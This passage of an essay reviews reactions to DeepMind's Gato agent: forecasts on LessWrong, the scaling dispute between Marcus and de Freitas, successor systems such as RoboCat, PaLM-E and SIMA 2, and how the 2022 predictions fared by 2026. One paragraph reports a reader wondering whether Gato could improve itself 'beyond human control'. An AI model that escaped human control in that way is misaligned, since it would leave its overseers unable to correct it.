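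The commenter also objected that Gato's weights stayed fixed after training and that it could not produce new training data for itself. Someone replied that language models can learn from their prompts without changing their weights, and that some of Gato's training tasks encouraged this kind of learning. The commenter answered that Gato would forget what it had learned because its context window was short. This was a fair answer, since the window held only six steps of block stacking.

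Gato had trained on one task that requires planning, Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares and a careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. But an RL agent had supplied the demonstrations, so a good score might only mean that Gato had learned to copy sensible moves.

Another reader asked whether larger versions of Gato, trained on more tasks, could eventually automate every job in the economy. The commenter expected these versions to improve steadily, but thought methods that could experiment and plan would overtake them. The commenter thought a larger Gato would gain mostly from its new demonstrations, and that an imitator could not do much better than the examples it had seen.

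There was some evidence against both points. A commenter under Udell's post noted that imitation can produce a model that outperforms its demonstrators, as Gato itself sometimes did. Researchers had already used a similar network, Trajectory Transformer, to plan, though unlike Gato it learned to predict what would happen next as well as what to do. The critic also did not think planning needed much innovation, since Dreamer could already do it. So while the objection is a good reason not to call Gato AGI, it gives little reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

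In another thread, a reader wondered whether training Gato on code and AI research papers would be enough for it to improve itself beyond human control. One commenter said there was "absolutely no way", arguing that Gato had only disconnected pieces of a model of the world and could not use them for long-term planning. Another agreed about Gato but gave the commenter no credit for the prediction, since such forecasts keep coming true "right up until it's too late". This second commenter asked instead what Gato could do with 10, 100 or 1,000 times the parameters, data and variety.

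| Version of Gato | Commenter's forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | Would no longer be bad at its tasks | 80% |
| 100 times larger | Nobody will build it | 95% |
| 1,000 times larger | Nobody will build it | 99.9% |
| 1,000 times larger, if someone does | Could handle, or quickly learn, almost any problem of the length it had trained on | 50% |

Training data was again the main obstacle. To imitate AI researchers, for example, a model would need detailed recordings of their work over weeks or months, and few people were likely to provide them. These forecasts make the critic's view more precise, but they are hard to score. The commenter admitted that the 80% forecast was vague, and the 50% forecast applies only to a model that the commenter was almost certain nobody would build.

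### Errors that persist

Marcus made the most public criticism in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, his reply to de Freitas. He used "Alt Intelligence" to mean using massive amounts of data as a substitute for intelligence, with little interest in how people think. He thought the approach was reasonable to try but its supporters were far too confident.

Marcus argued that the errors had not gone away. DALL-E 2 could paint an astronaut riding a horse, but it had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures, got some of them badly wrong, and Gato mixed brilliance with complete incomprehension. Marcus wrote that if one of his children routinely made such mistakes, he would take them to a neurologist immediately. The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker had described similar failures in neural networks in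 1988, including trouble with compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are arranged. Networks had since become vastly larger but still made these kinds of errors.

Marcus granted that large amounts of data had beaten carefully programmed knowledge in most areas of AI, but he called it "sheer inductive folly" to assume that a strategy that had worked on some problems would work on all of them. He also pointed out that most ordinary software still depends on human knowledge. His example was Flash Fill, which uses classical programming to learn from a single example how to fill in a spreadsheet column.

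Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles", but admitted the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that bigger models alone would not be enough. Both men thought AI needed new ideas, but de Freitas expected them to come from engineering, while Marcus wanted more from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. The cubes were Marcus's best evidence, because they cast doubt on de Freitas's claim that big networks have no trouble with symbols.

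Marcus was pleased that not everyone at DeepMind agreed with de Freitas. Murray Shanahan, a researcher there who had posted examples of Flamingo's mistakes, saw "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would lead to human-level generalization. The results on new tasks support this claim, which is more modest than Marcus's because it concerns what Gato had shown and leaves open what larger models might do.

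Marcus made his case to a wider audience in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, published in Scientific American, where he wrote that human-level AI was probably still decades away. He looked at three captions Gato had produced for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was correct, another described a man throwing the ball at the pitcher, and the third described a batter and a catcher who were not in the picture. He was more worried about errors outside the laboratory. For example, a Tesla on autopilot had driven toward a worker carrying a stop sign, apparently because it could recognize people and stop signs separately but not together.

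He also accused companies of avoiding peer review by announcing their results in press releases. That complaint is fair about some AI products, but Reed and colleagues eventually put the Gato paper through public review.

Gato's mistakes with language are weak evidence about scaling, because it was trained on so little text. A commenter in *A Generalist Agent New DeepMind Publication* made this point about its sample conversations, in which Gato named Marseille as the capital of France. Plain text made up only about 35 billion of its training tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for GPT-3, a far larger model. A small language model with so little training would be expected to converse about that poorly. Marcus's examples from DALL-E 2 and Flamingo are better evidence, because OpenAI and DeepMind built those models specifically to work with pictures and words.

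A few months later, Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, compared the scaling hypothesis to a climber mistaking a lower peak for the summit. He argued that systems usually need a new structure when they grow, just as no one could run a company the size of Amazon with bigger spreadsheets. He also noted that people hear and read about a billion words in a lifetime, while GPT-3 needed 45 terabytes of text. This difference in learning efficiency matters, but it doesn't show that an inefficient method must fail. Henney thought progress might come from smaller models and gave Gato as an example, but DeepMind had kept Gato small so that it could control a robot.

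Scott Alexander gave the most direct answer to Marcus in June, in an exchange about language models and image generators rather than Gato. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and failed many of the reasoning questions Marcus put to it. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters and failed fewer. Alexander made a rough comparison, which he called irresponsible, that gave the human brain the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. He did not see how the failures of such small and improving models could prove that a much larger one would fail too.

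Marcus thought the systems lacked a model of how the world works, and that more data would not provide one. Alexander suspected that people build such models gradually out of simpler pattern-matching. He put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child's answers are limited evidence, but they show that wrong answers alone cannot prove that a mind has no model of the world.

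Alexander is right that failures at one size do not show what will happen at a larger size, especially when the failures are becoming less common. But past improvement does not guarantee that models will keep improving until they reach human level, and Alexander did not say that they would. He put the chance that his account of the mind was right at close to 50%.

Marcus offered to bet that, within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many failures of reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, and made his own forecasts instead. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, such that it might beat a ten-year-old at them. He was 90% confident that the first system most people agreed was AGI would descend from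 the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3. He gave a 66% chance that it would also do so without the symbolic methods Marcus wanted, and a 40% chance that it would need no major new idea beyond additions such as sensors and a longer context window.

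## June 2022 to December 2026: what later systems and forecasts showed

After Hassabis said that DeepMind was scaling Gato up, some people on LessWrong expected a much larger version within months. In a thread called *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, their estimates of its size ranged from 5 billion to 200 billion parameters. No such model came out under Gato's name. RoboCat, which DeepMind built on Gato's architecture and presented in June 2023, had 1.18 billion parameters, the same as Gato.

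### RoboCat: the same size, fewer kinds of task

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) kept Gato's context window of 1,024 tokens but left out the games, captions and conversation. The model was trained only to handle objects with robot arms, on 240 tasks, and fine-tuned on 13 more. Each task was specified with a picture of the finished job, such as an apple in a bowl.

LessWrong commenters had objected that Gato could not predict what a camera would show next or produce new training data for itself. RoboCat partly did both. It learned to predict the camera image five steps ahead, which improved its performance, although it did not use the predictions to plan. The researchers also fine-tuned RoboCat on human demonstrations of new tasks, let it practice on real robots, and added the recordings to the next version's training data. People still started and stopped the data collection.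 RoboCat learned only by imitation, and Bousmalis and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

On a block-stacking test with familiar shapes, RoboCat succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 78% for Gato and 79% for a system that only stacked blocks. When stacking a blue block on a green one, RoboCat succeeded in 88% of attempts after 500 demonstrations, compared with Gato's 60%, but unlike Gato, that version of RoboCat had already trained on those blocks.

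In the more important comparison, RoboCat outperformed a version of the same size that had trained on only some of its tasks. It did better even on those tasks, and it adapted better to new ones. Training on more robot tasks therefore helped, but the experiment does not show whether Atari games or conversation would have helped too, because neither version trained on them.

### When other data helps

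Results on Atari were less encouraging. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 41 Atari games in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, released the same month as Gato. Averaged over the middle half of the games, the network reached 126% of the human score, while its training data averaged 101%. That data came from recordings of RL agents at every stage from beginner to expert. The network learned to predict future scores as well as actions, so the researchers could steer it toward moves that usually led to high scores. A model trained on recordings can therefore beat its average demonstration, but networks that specialized in one game still performed best.

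Training on internet data helped more. *PaLM-E* (2023) describes a version of Google's language model PaLM that also takes in images and robot data. On two planning tasks with only 320 examples each, a model trained on data from one robot succeeded 31% and 33% of the time. Training on the full mixture raised those rates to 74% and 75%. Less than a tenth of that mixture came from robots, and most of the rest was pictures and text from the internet. But PaLM-E writes plans in words and leaves the movements to other programs, so the result shows that internet data can help a model decide what a robot should do, which is easier than controlling its arm.

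*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) tested robot movement directly, using data from many laboratories. On robots with little data of their own, a small network of 35 million parameters had a 50% higher average success rate when it also trained on data from other robots. On a robot with plenty of data, adding the other robots' data lowered the small network's success rate from 92% to 73%, an example of negative transfer. A 55-billion-parameter model trained on the combined data scored 91%. The two models also differed in design and earlier training, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

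Another experiment in the same work isolated the effect of model size. The researchers tested one robot on skills that appeared only in another robot's data. A model with 5 billion parameters succeeded 14.5% of the time, while one with 55 billion, trained on the same data, succeeded 75.8% of the time. Kokotajlo had expected this pattern in 2022.

Training on web data mattered just as much. In a separate comparison, a 5-billion-parameter model that started from random weights failed at all of these skills, while one first trained on web images and text succeeded 48.7% of the time. This fits Shah's suggestion that a network learns more reusable features from real photographs than from Atari games.

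### Negative transfer in 2025 and 2026

Later work shows that the benefit of training on other robots' data depends on how much data a robot already has. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) used one model to control three kinds of robot, including a humanoid. Adding data from the other robots generally helped, with the largest gain for the humanoid, which had the least data, and a smaller gain for the robot that had the most. Some skills carried over to a robot that had no training examples of them.

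The largest of these comparisons, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026), came from the Toyota Research Institute and covered 89 robot models in 58,000 simulated trials and 2,835 real ones. Training on images with text and on data from other robots made the models better at unfamiliar tasks and following instructions. Training on robot data alone damaged the models' initial understanding of images and language.

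Training on mixed data can still hurt performance. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLAFlow*, trained models on about 5,000 hours of recordings from many robots. When the models learned only to predict actions, as Gato did on its control tasks, the training tended to make them worse at tasks that differed greatly from the recordings. This effect was smaller when the models also learned to describe the actions in words or to predict what would happen next. Some of the negative transfer in earlier systems may therefore have come from what they were trained to predict rather than from the variety of their data.

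Extra data may also be useless until a model has learned the basics of a task. In *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a robot new cameras and grippers, then tested whether recordings from the old hardware still helped.

| Task and new-hardware data | New data only | With old data added |
|---|---|---|
| Flower insertion, early data | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Flower insertion, more and better data | 23.3% | 86.7% |
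| Pen insertion, most data | 85.0% | 93.3% |

*Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a similar threshold for learning from videos of people. The videos helped robot models that had already trained on varied robot data, but did not help models with little such training and may have harmed some. If the same is true of Gato's tasks, its four held-out tests could have missed benefits that a better-trained model would have shown.

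*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes playing many games with one network from playing a game the network has never seen, and credits Gato only with the first. The closest recent work to Gato's method is *NitroGen* (2026), which describes a model that learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, this training raised success rates by up to 52% relative to a model trained from scratch. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a 52% relative gain.

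*Game-TARS* (2025) reports scores near or above human players' scores on most of the unseen browser games in its test. The test was lenient because the researchers counted the best of at least five runs and paused the games while the model computed its next move. Even so, Gato never came close to playing unfamiliar games this well.

### How newer agents are trained

SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games, shows how far training methods have moved from Gato's. According to *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), the researchers started with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller general-purpose models. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing games, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its other abilities. They also added examples in which a larger Gemini model had written out the reasoning behind a player's actions. Finally, they used reinforcement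 learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

| | Gato | SIMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A pretrained Gemini model |
| Source of demonstrations | Mostly RL agents | Mostly people |
| Form of actions | Tokens for buttons and motor commands | Text that software converts into key presses and mouse movements |
| Reasoning in words | No | Yes |
| RL after imitation | No | Yes |

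Gato and SIMA 2 both handle pictures, words and actions in a single sequence, and both learned much of their behavior by imitation. But Gato learned language from a small amount of text alongside everything else, while SIMA 2 started with a model that could already hold a conversation. On the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players, though it remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. It could also practice in a new game while other Gemini models set it tasks and scored its attempts.

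Users can draw on the game screen to show SIMA 2 a path or an object. This is close to following an arrow drawn on a picture, the combined skill that Shah had found missing in Gato.

Shah had also expected separate networks that call on one another as tools to be more useful for some time. The Gemini Robotics Team built its system this way. One model plans the task, searches the web if necessary, checks progress, and uses a second model as a tool to move the robot. To pack a suitcase for London, for example, the first model might look up the weather and instruct the second to pack a raincoat.

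The most capable general agents of 2026 are language models that work mainly on computers, where they write code, search the web and use other programs. Their developers train them to predict text and other data, then use reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the result. Like Gato, they learn by next-token prediction, which Gato took from earlier language models. Their developers do not use Gato's distinctive step, which was to train hundreds of specialist agents and then train one network to imitate them.

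### How the 2022 predictions fared

*What will the scaled up GATO look like?* credits Kokotajlo with the idea of asking for specific forecasts, and he appears to have written the first full set. RoboCat is the closest match to the "Gato II" he had in mind.

| Forecast for Gato II | Confidence | Result for RoboCat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 50 billion parameters | 75% | Wrong: 1.18 billion |
| Context window two to four times as long | 75% | Wrong: unchanged |
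| No significant new algorithms | 75% | Roughly right |
| A bigger suite of tasks | 90% | Wrong: fewer tasks, all with robots |
| Better on most tasks than a version trained on one task | 70% | Probably right, though the single-task rivals had a different design |
| Gains more than a similar language model from reasoning step by step | 60% | Not tested |
| Below human level on new Atari games | 90% | Not tested |

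Google's Gemini is only loosely a successor to Gato, since it did not begin as an agent trained on demonstrations, but a later commenter in the thread argued that it was the real scaled-up Gato. If so, the forecasts were too cautious, because in 2024 Google announced a version of Gemini that could take in a million tokens, about 1,000 times as many as Gato.

The same difficulty applies to another commenter's forecast, made with 95% confidence, that nobody would build a Gato 100 times larger. PaLM-E came out within a year, and its largest version had 562 billion parameters, 476 times as many as Gato. But nobody appears to have trained a model that size on Gato-style demonstrations. The commenter was right that demonstrations would be an obstacle but did not foresee that developers would get around it by starting with language models.

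Most of Udell's forecasts run to 2032, so it is too early to judge more than their progress. Waymo, another Alphabet company, carries passengers without a driver in several American cities, so self-driving works as a service in some places but not yet everywhere people drive. Customer-service chatbots are common, but companies have had trouble relying on them. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, said that Klarna, a payments company that had used AI for much of its customer service, was among the firms retreating from an all-in approach.

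Household robots are further behind. DeepMind introduced control of a robot's whole body in July 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented a model with better dexterity and reliability. These announcements show the technology is improving, but they are not evidence that robots can do the chores in an ordinary home.

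The first half of Udell's Turing test forecast came true early. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time. The judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Udell also predicted that in 2032 AI would still fail a test with a determined, expert judge.

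After 2022, Metaculus forecasters came to expect "weakly general AI" too soon. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* reports that in spring 2023 they expected it in a little over two years, or around mid-2025. The question had not resolved by then, and by July 2026 the median forecast had moved to September 2027.

A commenter on that post fitted a straight line to the forecasts for the stricter question, which had been falling by 5.5 years a year. The line pointed to AGI on October 9, 2025, or October 31, 2023 if only forecasts made since the start of 2022 were used. Both dates have passed without the question resolving, which shows that a short trend in opinion is a poor guide to the technology. Another commenter thought the forecasts had started falling in December 2021, months before Gato, though others considered the data too noisy to tell.

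### Marcus and de Freitas

Marcus kept returning to de Freitas's tweet. Late in 2022, he wrote that de Freitas had never replied to his criticisms, and gave three reasons why scaling might fail: too little data, too little computing power, and tasks on which larger models do no better. His example of such a task was a test of implied meaning, such as what "I wore gloves" means in reply to a question about leaving fingerprints. The best model scored 80.6%, and size made little difference for most models. These results were reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but they could not show how models trained with new methods would perform.

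By February 2025, Marcus was arguing that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI. He pointed out that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used 15 times as much computing power as Grok 2 and still made basic mistakes. He accepted that giving models more time to reason would help with some problems, but expected gains mainly in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data.

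That article quotes de Freitas as wanting models that are "bigger, safer, compute efficient [etc]". The "[etc]" leaves out his calls for smarter memory, innovative data, and learning from both live and recorded experience. Marcus was therefore refuting a stronger claim than de Freitas had made, as Marcus himself had partly admitted in 2022. SIMA 2 is closer to what de Freitas described, since it learned first from recordings and then from its own play.

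In late 2025, after NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that he had been vindicated. He cited a growing number of researchers with doubts about scaling, including Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" de Freitas had endorsed. He called for systems that combine neural networks with symbols and that model how the world works.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but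 models reached 94% by September.

Todd's evidence counts heavily against the idea that progress had stalled. It is weaker against Marcus's narrower claims, because he had expected reasoning models to improve at mathematics, and because developers had changed their methods as well as their scale.

De Freitas was less involved in the later work on Gato's design. Bousmalis and colleagues thanked him for general advice on RoboCat, and he had left DeepMind by February 2025.

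### Timelines at the end of 2026

Kokotajlo, who had called Gato "sub-human-level AGI" without changing his forecast, later founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

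They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. This is a much higher standard than Udell's subhuman AGI, and AI that met it could probably pass the adversarial Turing test he expected it to fail in 2032. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is more direct evidence about AI research than Gato's game scores were, but the forecast depends on whether the estimate is right and whether any speedup extends to work that is harder to check than code.
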